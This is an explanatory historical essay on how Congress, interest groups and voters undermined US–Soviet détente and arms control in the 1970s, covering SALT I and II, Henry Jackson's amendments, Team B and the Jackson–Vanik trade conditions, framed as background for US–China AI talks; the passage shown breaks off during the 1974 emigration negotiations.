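# The US domestic backlash against détente and Soviet arms control, and what it implies for AI talks with China

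## What was détente, and how could Congress and voters stop it?

Détente, French for "relaxation", was the American policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through summits, trade and arms agreements. It lasted from roughly 1969 to 1979, under Presidents Richard Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. Their Soviet counterpart was Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Communist Party. *Détente*, by the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, traces the word's diplomatic use to at least the early twentieth century.

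Détente produced the first limits on the main US and Soviet nuclear weapons, but it lost support in the United States during the 1970s. Congress attached conditions to trade. President Ford stopped using the word "détente" in an election year. The second large arms treaty, SALT II, never came to a Senate vote. Then in 1988 Ronald Reagan, who had called détente "a one-way street", won Senate approval, 93 to 5, for the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In September 2026 the United States and China set up official talks on AI, and any resulting agreement will have to survive the same American institutions.

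### What each side wanted

When Nixon took office in January 1969, more than 500,000 American military personnel were in the Vietnam war, Congress was cutting the defence budget, and the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, according to Henry Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, ran détente day to day. During the campaign, Nixon had promised to restore "clear-cut American military superiority". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013), he told reporters soon after the inauguration that "sufficiency" was a better term, and he never again set superiority as a goal.

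Nixon and Kissinger wanted to slow Soviet missile building, which was adding about 200 launchers a year while the United States added none, and to get Moscow to push its ally North Vietnam towards a settlement. They also hoped to agree on some rules of conduct, so that a quarrel in the Middle East would stay well short of nuclear war. Kissinger spoke of an effort "to manage the emergence of Soviet power", and friendship was not the goal.

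Their method was linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. If Moscow wanted progress on trade or arms, it had to show restraint elsewhere. The State Department disliked linkage and preferred to negotiate each issue on its merits. Moscow also used linkage when it made a summit conditional on progress over Berlin. By Kissinger's account, the summit moved forward quickly after his secret July 1971 trip to China became public. Congress later used linkage against Kissinger's own bargains.

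Brezhnev wanted recognition of the Soviet Union as a military equal, and of the borders that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe. He also wanted a calmer Europe, which would make it easier to move forces to the Chinese border after a rift with China. Trade with the West promised some relief for the Soviet economy. According to ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, Brezhnev told Ford in 1974 that the billions going into nuclear weapons "would be much better spent for the benefit of the people".

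Accounts differ on how much Washington conceded on Eastern Europe. Kissinger, who is defending his own record, writes that the Soviet ambassador repeatedly asked for acceptance of Soviet domination there and never got it as far as the countries' internal conditions were concerned. Siegelbaum counts the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries recognised the post-war borders, as a major Soviet victory. The ChinaFile essay puts more weight on the human rights principles that Moscow accepted in the same document, which later gave dissidents room to organise. These last two readings are compatible, since Moscow gained recognition of the borders immediately and faced the dissidents' challenge later.

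American officials thought Moscow was still competing with the United States. In October 1972, five months after the first Nixon–Brezhnev summit, the CIA's *The USSR and the Changing Scene in Europe* (1972) judged that Soviet leaders hoped to draw Western Europe away from the United States while keeping their position in the East. Critics of détente made much the same charge for the rest of the decade.

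### Weapons, satellites and tariffs

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together known as SALT I. One of them, the ABM Treaty, limited anti-ballistic missiles, the interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each and barred a defence of the whole national territory (Lang 2017, *SMDC History*). The reasoning was that a country that cannot shield itself cannot expect to escape retaliation if it strikes first, so it has little reason to strike.

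The second document, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missiles for five years. Its limits applied to launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of about three to two. Submarine tubes could rise from 656 to 710 on the American side and from 740 to 950 on the Soviet side, but only if each country scrapped older launchers to make room. Before any such increase, the United States had about 1,710 launchers in total and the Soviet Union had 2,358.

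Launchers were only part of the balance. The United States was adding multiple-warhead missiles to its force, which could send each warhead to a separate target, and this gave it a lead in warheads. It also led in long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The Soviet Union led in heavy missiles, whose huge payload capacity ("throw-weight") seemed a possible threat to American missiles even in hardened silos. The State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes all these asymmetries. A senator could therefore argue that the agreement left the United States ahead or behind, depending on what he counted.

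Kissinger countered that the United States had given up nothing real. Building rates support this, because the American missile force had not grown since 1967. He also claimed that a Vietnam-era Congress would not have paid for new missiles anyway, which is harder to check.

Each side used "national technical means" to verify that the other was keeping the agreements. As EBSCO explains, the phrase covers spy satellites and any other technology that observes from outside the country. Both governments promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately conceal things from them. The agreements required no inspectors on the ground. Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because a satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads are on the missile inside.

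On trade, the Soviet Union wanted most-favoured-nation status, which it lacked. Despite its name, the status means only the ordinary low tariffs that a country gives most of its trading partners.

### The main agreements, 1969–1988

Most of these dates come from Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 106-71*, a study of treaties written for senators.

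- **November 1969:** The two governments open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).
- **May 1972:** Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I and a statement of Basic Principles for relations between the two countries.
- **July 1974:** They sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.
- **November 1974:** Ford and Brezhnev agree the framework of SALT II at Vladivostok.
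- **1975:** Thirty-five countries sign the Helsinki Accords.
- **June 1979:** Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II in Vienna.
- **January 1980:** Carter asks the Senate to delay SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
- **May 1986:** Reagan announces that the SALT limits will no longer govern American forces.
- **December 1987:** Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty.
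- **May 1988:** The Senate approves the INF Treaty.

### The domestic levers

The Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present concur. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* recounts that the framers had a precedent in the Continental Congress, where a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states.

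Opponents of a treaty have easier ways to stop it than assembling 34 votes against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the procedure. A treaty goes first to the Foreign Relations Committee, and if the committee doesn't act, the treaty stays pending from one Congress to the next. On the floor, a simple majority can amend the text or attach reservations to the resolution of approval. If the Senate changes the text, the president has to go back to the other government, so a "killer amendment" that would force renegotiation can defeat a treaty without a direct vote against it. The Senate didn't vote down any arms treaty with Moscow in these years, but it left some pending. Ford submitted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1976, and the Senate approved it in 1990, after negotiators had written new verification protocols.

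A president cannot avoid Congress by calling an arms deal something other than a treaty. A 1961 law allows him to commit the country to reducing its armaments only through a treaty or with the authority of further legislation. Legislation needs majorities in both houses rather than two thirds of the Senate. Nixon used legislation for the Interim Agreement, which the State Department (1972) described as limited in scope and time. That threshold was easier to meet, but it let a majority write its own views into the law. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 92-448* (1972) opens by endorsing the part of the Basic Principles in which both countries disowned "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" at the other's expense, which gave senators a written standard for judging Soviet behaviour.

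A president can promise a foreign government lower tariffs, but he needs both the House and Senate to pass a law to deliver them, so Congress can stop the bargain by doing nothing or by adding conditions. In March 1974 Kissinger told the Senate Finance Committee that détente might collapse and the danger of nuclear war might increase if Congress kept trade barriers in place over Soviet restrictions on Jewish emigration. *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (JTA, 1974) also reports that he would welcome a compromise, so the warning was at least partly a bargaining position.

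Both houses also control the defence budget, and they can use it against either side in a dispute over arms control. In 1972 the Nixon administration and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build the missile defence site around Washington that the ABM Treaty permitted. Congress provided no money, and the administration quietly dropped the idea. Doves, the politicians who favoured negotiation, won that dispute. Hawks, who distrusted the adversary and put military strength first, could use the same power to prevent cuts. In the late 1990s Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to retire certain nuclear weapons until the later START II treaty took effect.

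The Senate alone confirms ambassadors, cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, by simple majority. Rejecting a nominee can keep a particular negotiator or secretary out of office, but it cannot stop a president who is determined to pursue the same policy with someone else. Senators can also use a nomination to put their doubts on record. When the Senate debated Kissinger's appointment as secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, backed him while complimenting a colleague on his "note of caution" about détente (Congressional Record, 1973).

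The last check is the voters, who cannot reject a treaty but can replace the president who would have to defend it, or frighten him into changing course beforehand. They can do this in the primaries, where a party's own supporters choose its candidate, and in the general election. In 1976 the party of the sitting president, Gerald Ford, adopted a platform, reproduced by the Ford Library, that called an arms agreement that could not pass the test of verification "worse than no agreement at all" and demanded freer emigration for Soviet Jews, Christians and Muslims. The 1980 election had a more direct effect, as neither Reagan, who won it, nor his successor, George Bush, ever asked the Senate to take up SALT II.

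### The high point of 1972

In the summer of 1972, almost nobody in Congress used any of these methods against SALT I. The Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously, and on 3 August the full Senate passed the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The dissenters were James Buckley, a Conservative from New York, and James Allen, a Democrat from Alabama. They called the treaty immoral because it gave up an available means of defending Americans against nuclear attack. Two weeks later the House approved the Interim Agreement by 330 to 7, according to Voteview's roll-call database (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*).

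Senators' speeches on the day of the vote were more guarded than the result. Gale McGee, a Wyoming Democrat, supported SALT I as "only a small beginning" and warned against euphoria (Congressional Record, 1972). He argued that the Soviets negotiated with strength and that the United States had to keep its own. Muskie voted for the treaty for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted lower defence spending and a halt to new offensive weapons, and he found it "bitterly disappointing" that the Senate had just been working on a procurement bill that continued the build-up. Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota Democrat, thought any attempt to regain superiority would only set off another arms race.

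So the 88 votes included people who expected SALT I to preserve American strength and people who expected it to save money, and the next agreement was unlikely to satisfy both. Congress wrote some of the doubt into law when it approved the Interim Agreement, adopting an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, that urged the president to accept no future treaty that left the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Seven years later Carter signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings for both sides, but he could not get it to a vote.

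## Who turned against détente, and why did Democrats lead the attack?

Senator Henry Jackson, who used a 1972 amendment to request equal limits in any future treaty, was the most effective opponent of détente in Congress. He was a Democrat with a liberal record on most domestic questions, as were many of his allies. Conservative Republicans distrusted Moscow as much as he did, but until January 1977 opposing détente meant attacking presidents of their own party, a problem Democrats did not have. The Democrats' Senate majority also let Jackson chair an arms control subcommittee. The party was fighting over Vietnam as well, so its dispute about Soviet missiles was partly about who should lead it.

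### Jackson and the demand for equal numbers

Jackson grew up in Everett, Washington, the son of Norwegian immigrants, and won a House seat in 1940 as a supporter of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. *Securing Peace* (Atkinson 2012), a sympathetic account, traces his foreign policy views to the years that followed. Germany had occupied Norway, and in April 1945 Jackson saw the concentration camp at Buchenwald. On a visit to Norway that winter, he heard reports of Soviet conduct that made him more suspicious of the Soviet Union. Norwegian doctors treated him on the same trip, which strengthened his support for national health insurance.

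Opponents called Henry Jackson "the senator from Boeing", after the aerospace company in his home state. Binyamini (2022) argues in *Henry “Scoop” Jackson and the Jewish Cold Warriors* that he had material reasons to resist any slowing of weapons development. Boeing jobs probably did matter to him, but they don't explain his campaign for Soviet citizens' right to emigrate. In January 1974 he also proposed capping each side's long-range arsenal at 1,760, well below the 2,400 that Ford and Brezhnev agreed later that year.

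Jackson also had a grievance against Nixon. In 1969 he had helped Nixon save Safeguard, a planned missile defence system, by 51 votes to 49, and Nixon was grateful enough to tell his party not to fund Jackson's Republican opponent in 1970. In March 1971 Kissinger warned Nixon that if they broke faith over missile defence, Jackson would "never forgive us". In May 1972 the ABM Treaty cut Safeguard from twelve planned sites to two.

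Jackson wanted to defeat SALT I but did not have the votes in an election year, so he proposed an amendment that set a standard of equality for the next treaty. Two of his staff drafted it: Dorothy Fosdick, a former State Department official, and Richard Perle, a young protégé of the RAND nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Jackson told the Senate that whether SALT I itself amounted to equality was "beside the point", which let senators vote for both the agreement and the amendment. William Fulbright, Edmund Muskie and Stuart Symington, all Democrats, replied that the two arsenals should be equal overall but did not have to match system by system. The amendment passed 56 to 35 after more than a month of debate.

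The White House disliked the amendment but accepted it because Jackson had threatened to withdraw his support for both SALT I and the new Trident submarine. Nixon's press secretary then played it down, saying it was not part of the agreement with Moscow. Symington complained to Kissinger that the administration had signed a deal and then sided with the man attacking it. The amendment carried no legal penalty, but it had political force because any president who agreed to unequal numbers would have to explain why he had ignored a recorded vote.

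Jackson also influenced who negotiated. Gerald Smith, who had led the SALT I delegation, later accused Jackson of destroying the careers of officials who had worked on the agreement. Atkinson calls this a strong accusation but confirms that Jackson blocked the promotions of Raymond Garthoff and General Royal Allison, and that he had a say in choosing negotiators such as his ally General Edward Rowny. When Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, wrote to senators in 1979 to argue against SALT II, he cited Rowny's support for his figures.

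Kissinger later dated the revolt against détente to 1973, when war in the Middle East and the treatment of Soviet Jews became issues. Atkinson thinks this is too late, and Jackson's 1972 amendment supports that view for Jackson. But most of the coalition around him formed later, after the Democrats badly lost that year's presidential election.

### The Democrats after Vietnam

By 1970 many Democrats had concluded from Vietnam that the United States spent too much on arms and intervened too readily against communism, but Jackson thought the Soviet threat had not changed. Anti-war activists backed a challenger against him in that year's Senate primary, which he won easily. In 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, proposed withdrawing some American troops from Europe, and Jackson helped defeat the proposal by 63 to 36.

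Jackson's side lost the Democratic presidential nomination in 1972. George McGovern, a senator from South Dakota, ran on ending the Vietnam War and making deep cuts to defence spending, and new party rules gave more weight to the young and anti-war delegates who favoured him. Jackson carried only his home state, but he stayed in the race until the convention as the last alternative to McGovern. In November McGovern won only Massachusetts and the District of Columbia. He lost 42 per cent of people who called themselves Democrats, according to *The 1972 Election*.

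Jackson's allies took McGovern's defeat as proof that the party had moved too far left on defence. The result is weak evidence that voters disliked détente, because Nixon had signed SALT I six months earlier. He had also timed an economic upturn for the campaign and prematurely announced a ceasefire in Vietnam.

In December 1972 Jackson's supporters founded the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, with the slogan "Come Home, Democrats", a reply to McGovern's "Come home, America". The encyclopedia entry *Coalition for a Democratic Majority* lists Perle and the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick among its prominent members, alongside Tom Foley and Les Aspin, who remained leading Democrats for the next two decades. People later called many in this wing neoconservatives, meaning Democrats who opposed détente and wanted higher defence spending but were often liberal on domestic policy. Their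 main magazine was *Commentary*, a monthly edited by Norman Podhoretz. Jackson's office trained so many of them that the historian Justin Vaïsse, whom Binyamini quotes, called it a "nursery for neoconservatives".

The coalition also needed votes and organisation, which came from groups with their own reasons to oppose détente. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, was a fierce anti-communist, and his members were losing jobs to imports. Immigrants from Eastern Europe opposed Soviet rule over the countries they had left. Jewish activists wanted Moscow to let Soviet Jews emigrate, and Jackson offered them a way to press for this through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied Soviet trade benefits to emigration.

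Among Republicans, Ronald Reagan and Senator James Buckley shared the strategic objections, and James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, was Jackson's ally in the cabinet. Jackson's allies agreed on little else, but a union leader and a Reagan Republican could both work with him because he asked them to agree only on policy toward the Soviet Union.

### The argument over détente

Nitze gave the fullest version of the strategic case in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. He was a Democrat and a former deputy secretary of defence who had resigned from the SALT delegation in 1974. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out his reasoning. The United States had expected Moscow to stop adding launchers once it had caught up, but Moscow kept building. Once Moscow fitted its heavy missiles with multiple warheads, the American lead in warheads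 would no longer offset the size of those missiles.

Nitze also thought that the Soviet Union, with its elaborate civil defence, seemed to be preparing to survive a nuclear war, while Americans planned to deter one. He calculated that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. He thought such an attack very unlikely, but he worried that in a crisis an American president who knew the calculations would back down, as Moscow had over Cuba in 1962, and that Soviet leaders who expected this would take more risks around the world. He believed that a modest treaty would make matters worse, because Congress would see less need to pay for new weapons.

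The critics had some reason to distrust reassurances about Soviet forces. In 1966 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976. It had 1,601, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA history by Garthoff, the official whose promotion Jackson had blocked. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was also adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

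The moral case against détente was that the Soviet government jailed dissidents and refused many citizens permission to leave. Jackson argued that Nixon and Kissinger had treated these abuses as a side issue in their talks. Trade and summits gave the regime money and respectability and required little in return. In September 1972, Jackson told Jewish leaders that it was time to put "our highest human values ahead of the trade dollar". He also thought that exposing repression would weaken the regime's claim to legitimacy, so he saw the moral and strategic aims as supporting each other. The human rights argument could also attract liberals who did not care about comparisons of missile size.

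Nixon replied that public demands would backfire. In April 1973 he warned Jewish leaders that pressure could bring more repression and told them, "You'll save more Jews my way." When senators questioned Kissinger that September, he answered the strategic case by saying that equality in every type of missile was unattainable, that the United States was ahead overall, and that an unlimited arms race would end in Soviet superiority.

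The numbers supported much of this. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. In 1980, after years of Soviet warhead production, the United States still had about 9,200 long-range warheads and bombs to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

In July 1976 Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate, heard both sides of the argument over the US-Soviet military balance at his mother's house in Plains, Georgia. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, said the balance was "not too bad" and that a lasting agreement would serve the country better than answering each Soviet programme with an American one. He still expected political pressure for new weapons, even though they "would not mean anything in military terms". Nitze called the trends "extremely negative". Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became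 Carter's secretaries of state and defence, objected that Nitze was describing a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence.

A year later Nitze told Brown that a war killing 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans would differ greatly from one with those figures reversed. Brown did not see how anyone could base policy on that difference when such estimates were so uncertain.

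Much of the dispute was about whether an advantage on paper would change how leaders behaved in peacetime. Counting missiles could not settle that, because the answer depended on what Soviet leaders believed. In 1976 the critics got a chance to examine the secret evidence.

### Team B

Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the official estimates understated the threat from Soviet forces. They asked the CIA to let outsiders study the same classified data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the agency's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

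The outsiders became known as "Team B". Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on Soviet objectives, whose members included Nitze and a younger analyst, Paul Wolfowitz. According to the panel's report, which the CIA has since released, the organisers deliberately chose people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They did not set up another team with a more optimistic view.

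Team B accused the CIA's analysts of treating each Soviet weapon in isolation and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that within ten years Moscow might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Most of its forecasts that can now be checked were wrong, as were some official estimates from the following years. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry.

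| Subject | American estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 (Team B) | 235 (CIA) |
| Mobile missile defence system | Expected (Team B) | Never fielded (CIA) |
| Typical miss distance of improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres (official) | 350–430 metres (Podvig) |
| Strength of missile silos, in pounds per square inch | 5,000 or more (official) | 1,500 at most (Podvig) |
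| Warheads on land-based missiles in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 (official) | 6,200–6,500 planned (Podvig) |

The miss distances matter most, because a warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside. The Soviet figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, but missiles fired at the United States would have flown 8,000 or 9,000 kilometres, and missiles generally lose accuracy with range. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike.

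Team B also described a relentless military build-up, unrestrained by the needs of the civilian economy. But Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years. His history with Jackson is a reason to read his harsher judgements with some care, but Podvig's Soviet documents support the same conclusion.

The evidence about intentions is more mixed. In interviews at the end of the Cold War, former Soviet officials described leaders who understood that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Team B was therefore partly right about Soviet military preparations, but it was wrong to infer that the leadership expected to win.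 Podvig found no sign of a first-strike plan and attributes the build-up mainly to the momentum of the arms industry, though he does not call the build-up benign.

Scholars also disagree about how much Team B changed official thinking. Podvig holds that it influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions. Garthoff credits it with making some CIA language more cautious, but argues that new missile tests in 1977 and 1978 caused the worst errors about accuracy. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the procedures and declined to judge which team was right. Team B's report still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of it and warned that the analytical faults it identified persist.

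Its political effect came sooner, because someone leaked its conclusions to the press around the time of the 1976 election. Opponents of arms control could then cite people who had seen the secret evidence.

### Forty votes against Paul Warnke

In February 1977, President Carter nominated Warnke as both director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief negotiator for SALT II. Warnke's article "Apes on a Treadmill" had called for a halt to the arms race and compared the two superpowers to primates. The critics thought he was the wrong man to negotiate with Moscow.

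Nitze testified against Warnke, though the two had been friends and Warnke had once worked under him at the Pentagon. Nitze listed the weapons Warnke had opposed, including the B-1 bomber, the Trident submarine and multiple warheads for American missiles, and argued that the country had to rebuild its strength before it could get a good treaty. But people remembered his testimony for an answer to a senator in which he seemed to call himself a "better American" than Warnke. Nitze later said he had misheard the question.

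Resentment probably played some part in Nitze's opposition. He was one of only two people on a ten-person transition list for senior national security posts who weren't given a job. Brown had suggested him for a top Pentagon post, but Carter refused because the meeting in Plains had gone so badly. But Nitze had already been making the same strategic argument in print for a year.

Muskie defended Warnke in the Senate, saying in a speech in the Congressional Record that the country had "a second chance" to slow the arms race after the disappointments of SALT I. On 9 March the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*. The same day it approved him as agency director by 70 to 29, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 42*. At least ten senators therefore voted for him as director but against him as negotiator.

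The vote on the negotiating post was a warning to Carter. Warnke won the simple majority he needed but fell nine votes short of the 67 that a treaty could require. This was an imperfect forecast, since senators can reject a nominee more easily than a signed treaty, and Carter had two years to win some of them over. When Warnke resigned in October 1978, with SALT II nearly finished, he cited personal commitments. But Washington Monthly reported that hard-line senators suspected Carter had pushed him out because more than a third of the Senate had opposed him.

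### The Committee on the Present Danger

By then Nitze had the support of the Committee on the Present Danger, named after a group that had campaigned for higher defence spending in 1950. Its organisers began meeting in March 1976 and formally founded it on 19 October, two weeks before the presidential election, according to meeting records listed by the Online Archive of California. Eugene Rostow, a Democrat and former State Department official, led it with Nitze, who chaired its policy studies.

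The committee's board eventually had 141 members from both parties, including Pipes and Podhoretz. They had titles and contacts, but the committee had no mass membership. Its organisers were already meeting in March 1976, before Team B did its work that summer and autumn. Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger*, a critical profile, nevertheless traces the group's revival to Team B. Pipes and Nitze belonged to both groups.

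To persuade people, the committee published pamphlets and position papers against SALT II and commissioned opinion polls to support its case, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds the committee's papers. Pipes's pamphlet *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?* drew wide and favourable coverage in 1977. Militarist Monitor's *Coalition for a Democratic Majority* says the coalition worked mainly on members of Congress while the committee worked on the public.

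The committee also had access to the government it was criticising. Nitze kept his security clearances and still did contract work for the Pentagon and the CIA, so officials could not easily dismiss him as uninformed. In August 1977 Carter met the committee at the White House and complained in his diary that its members had implied the country was "on the verge of catastrophe". But his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and Brzezinski's military assistant took the argument seriously. They worked privately on what they called "Paul Nitze's scenario", and *The Nitze Scenario* credits that scenario with pushing the administration to plan for limited nuclear war.

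Many members took office after Reagan won in 1980. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *National Security Group Reestablished With Focus on China Threat* counts 33 in national security posts. Powerbase's *Committee on the Present Danger*, from a wiki critical of the group, gives 32, including Reagan. The two sources view the group differently but give similar counts, so around thirty seems safe. William Casey became director of the CIA, Kirkpatrick became ambassador to the United Nations, and Perle went to the Pentagon.

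These appointments did not give the committee control of policy. Reagan had accepted membership but never took an active part, according to the Online Archive of California's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*. The committee was disappointed when he kept to the SALT II limits for the treaty's intended term, and it later doubted whether ratifying the INF Treaty was wise. Nitze had left the committee in 1981 to lead the American side in the INF negotiations.

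## How did the Jackson–Vanik amendment turn a trade bill into a limit on diplomacy?

Jackson's 1972 amendment on equal missile limits expressed an opinion about future treaties, but his next amendment had legal force. With Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, he denied the Soviet Union ordinary tariff rates and American government credits until it let its citizens emigrate. President Ford signed the measure on 3 January 1975 as part of the Trade Act. Moscow refused the terms within two weeks, and the trade agreement Nixon had negotiated in 1972 never took effect.

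### A tariff promise and an exit tax

In that agreement, signed in October 1972, each government promised the other most-favoured-nation status, and Moscow agreed to repay its debts for American supplies in the Second World War. A 1951 law had withdrawn ordinary tariffs from communist countries, so Congress had to vote before the Soviet Union could receive that status. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances purchases of American goods, could already lend to Soviet buyers without another vote if the administration approved.

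On 3 August 1972, about two months after Nixon visited Moscow, Soviet visa offices posted lists of the fees that university graduates would have to pay to leave the country. *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a Wende Museum history by a former refusenik (a Soviet Jew refused permission to emigrate), puts the fees at 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, at a time when a young engineer earned 100 to 120 roubles a month. A graduate therefore owed between three and ten years' pay, and people with higher degrees owed more. The government called this repayment for a free education. The fees fell mainly on Jews who hoped to move to Israel or the United States, according to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a survey written for Congress (Pregelj, 2005).

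Jackson presented his proposal to American Jewish leaders on 26 September. He had the support of 32 senators by early October and more than three quarters of the Senate by the following March. *A Cacophony of Voices* (Buyon 2018), a master's thesis, argues that Jackson pushed the amendment through himself while Jewish groups disagreed with one another, whereas histories of the campaign often credit a united Jewish lobby. Events in April 1973 fit the thesis's view. After meeting Nixon that month, Jewish leaders thanked him and Congress in a statement that did not mention the amendment. An American organiser then asked activists in Moscow to write to the leaders in favour of the amendment, and the leaders supported it publicly only after that letter.

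The threat of the amendment worked quickly. On 20 March 1973, four days after Jackson formally introduced it, Brezhnev complained to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the tax was endangering his planned visit to the United States. The tax had raised about 1.6 million roubles in two months. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. He did not want to repeal the tax, and he opposed written instructions because officials "might blurt out that these are tactical steps". Collection stopped and never resumed. Nixon told members of Congress that they no longer needed the amendment, but Jackson kept pushing for it because he wanted free emigration in general. In December 1973 the House adopted Vanik's version by 319 votes to 80.

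This was the amendment's clearest success, and it came 21 months before Congress finished passing the law. Brezhnev had also made the concession in a form he could deny or reverse.

### The conditions and the waiver

The law applies to "nonmarket economy" countries, which in practice meant communist ones, apart from those, such as Poland and Yugoslavia, that already had ordinary tariffs. It withholds most-favoured-nation status, government credits and guarantees, and any new commercial agreement. A country is ineligible if it:

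- denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
- charges more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the necessary documents; or
- imposes more than a nominal charge on people because they want to leave.

Under the House version, Ford would have had to certify that Moscow did none of these things, which was plainly untrue. The Senate therefore added a waiver that let the president suspend the conditions if he told Congress that doing so would "substantially promote" free emigration and that he had received assurances about the country's future conduct. This authority lasted 18 months. After that he had to ask for renewal every year, and either house could vote to end it.

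The requirement for assurances caused much of the later trouble. Brezhnev could let more people emigrate without admitting that a foreign legislature had asked him to, but a president who wanted to use the waiver had to tell Congress that Moscow had given those assurances.

### Two letters for two audiences

Kissinger spent much of 1974 carrying proposals between Jackson and Soviet officials. His *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which Ford read in August, describes the bargaining over emigration numbers. Jackson had wanted 100,000 emigrants a year and had come down to 75,000. Soviet leaders had let Kissinger say he expected 45,000, compared with about 35,000 in 1973, but they had since backed away from any figure. Three American Jewish leaders whom the White House consulted were also wary of setting a number, because it might become a ceiling.

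At breakfast in the White House on 15 August, Jackson offered a way round this. The *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian records him as saying, "The scheme is the letter, the response, and the interpretation." Kissinger would write to Jackson about Soviet practices without giving a figure, and Jackson would reply with his own interpretation. Kissinger had shown his letter to the Soviets and thought they could accept it, but he warned that interpretive statements would "overload the circuit". He also objected to yearly renewal, since "we can have this kind of debate every year".

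Kissinger and Jackson exchanged the letters on 18 October, and *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains both. Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" that Moscow would not punish people for applying to leave, for example by dismissing them from their jobs, or put unreasonable obstacles in their way, and that the exit tax would remain suspended. He assumed that emigration would rise promptly from the 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants.

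In his reply, Jackson set a benchmark of 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and stated that Ford proposed to use the same benchmark. He added that people who had handled secrets should become eligible to leave within three years. Kissinger had promised less. His letter said only that Jackson's understandings would be "among the considerations" when the president used the waiver.

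The arrangement depended on Congress being able to read the letters as a Soviet commitment while Moscow maintained that it had only described its own laws. Jackson made that ambiguity much harder to sustain when he made the letters public.

### Why Moscow could not accept the deal in public

Ford and Kissinger met Jackson, Vanik and Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, in the Oval Office on the morning of 18 October. When Ford began to mention "this deal with Brezhnev", Jackson replied, "I won't bring the Soviet Union in." Jackson then held a press conference at the White House, released both letters and told reporters that emigration should exceed 60,000 a year if Moscow acted in good faith.

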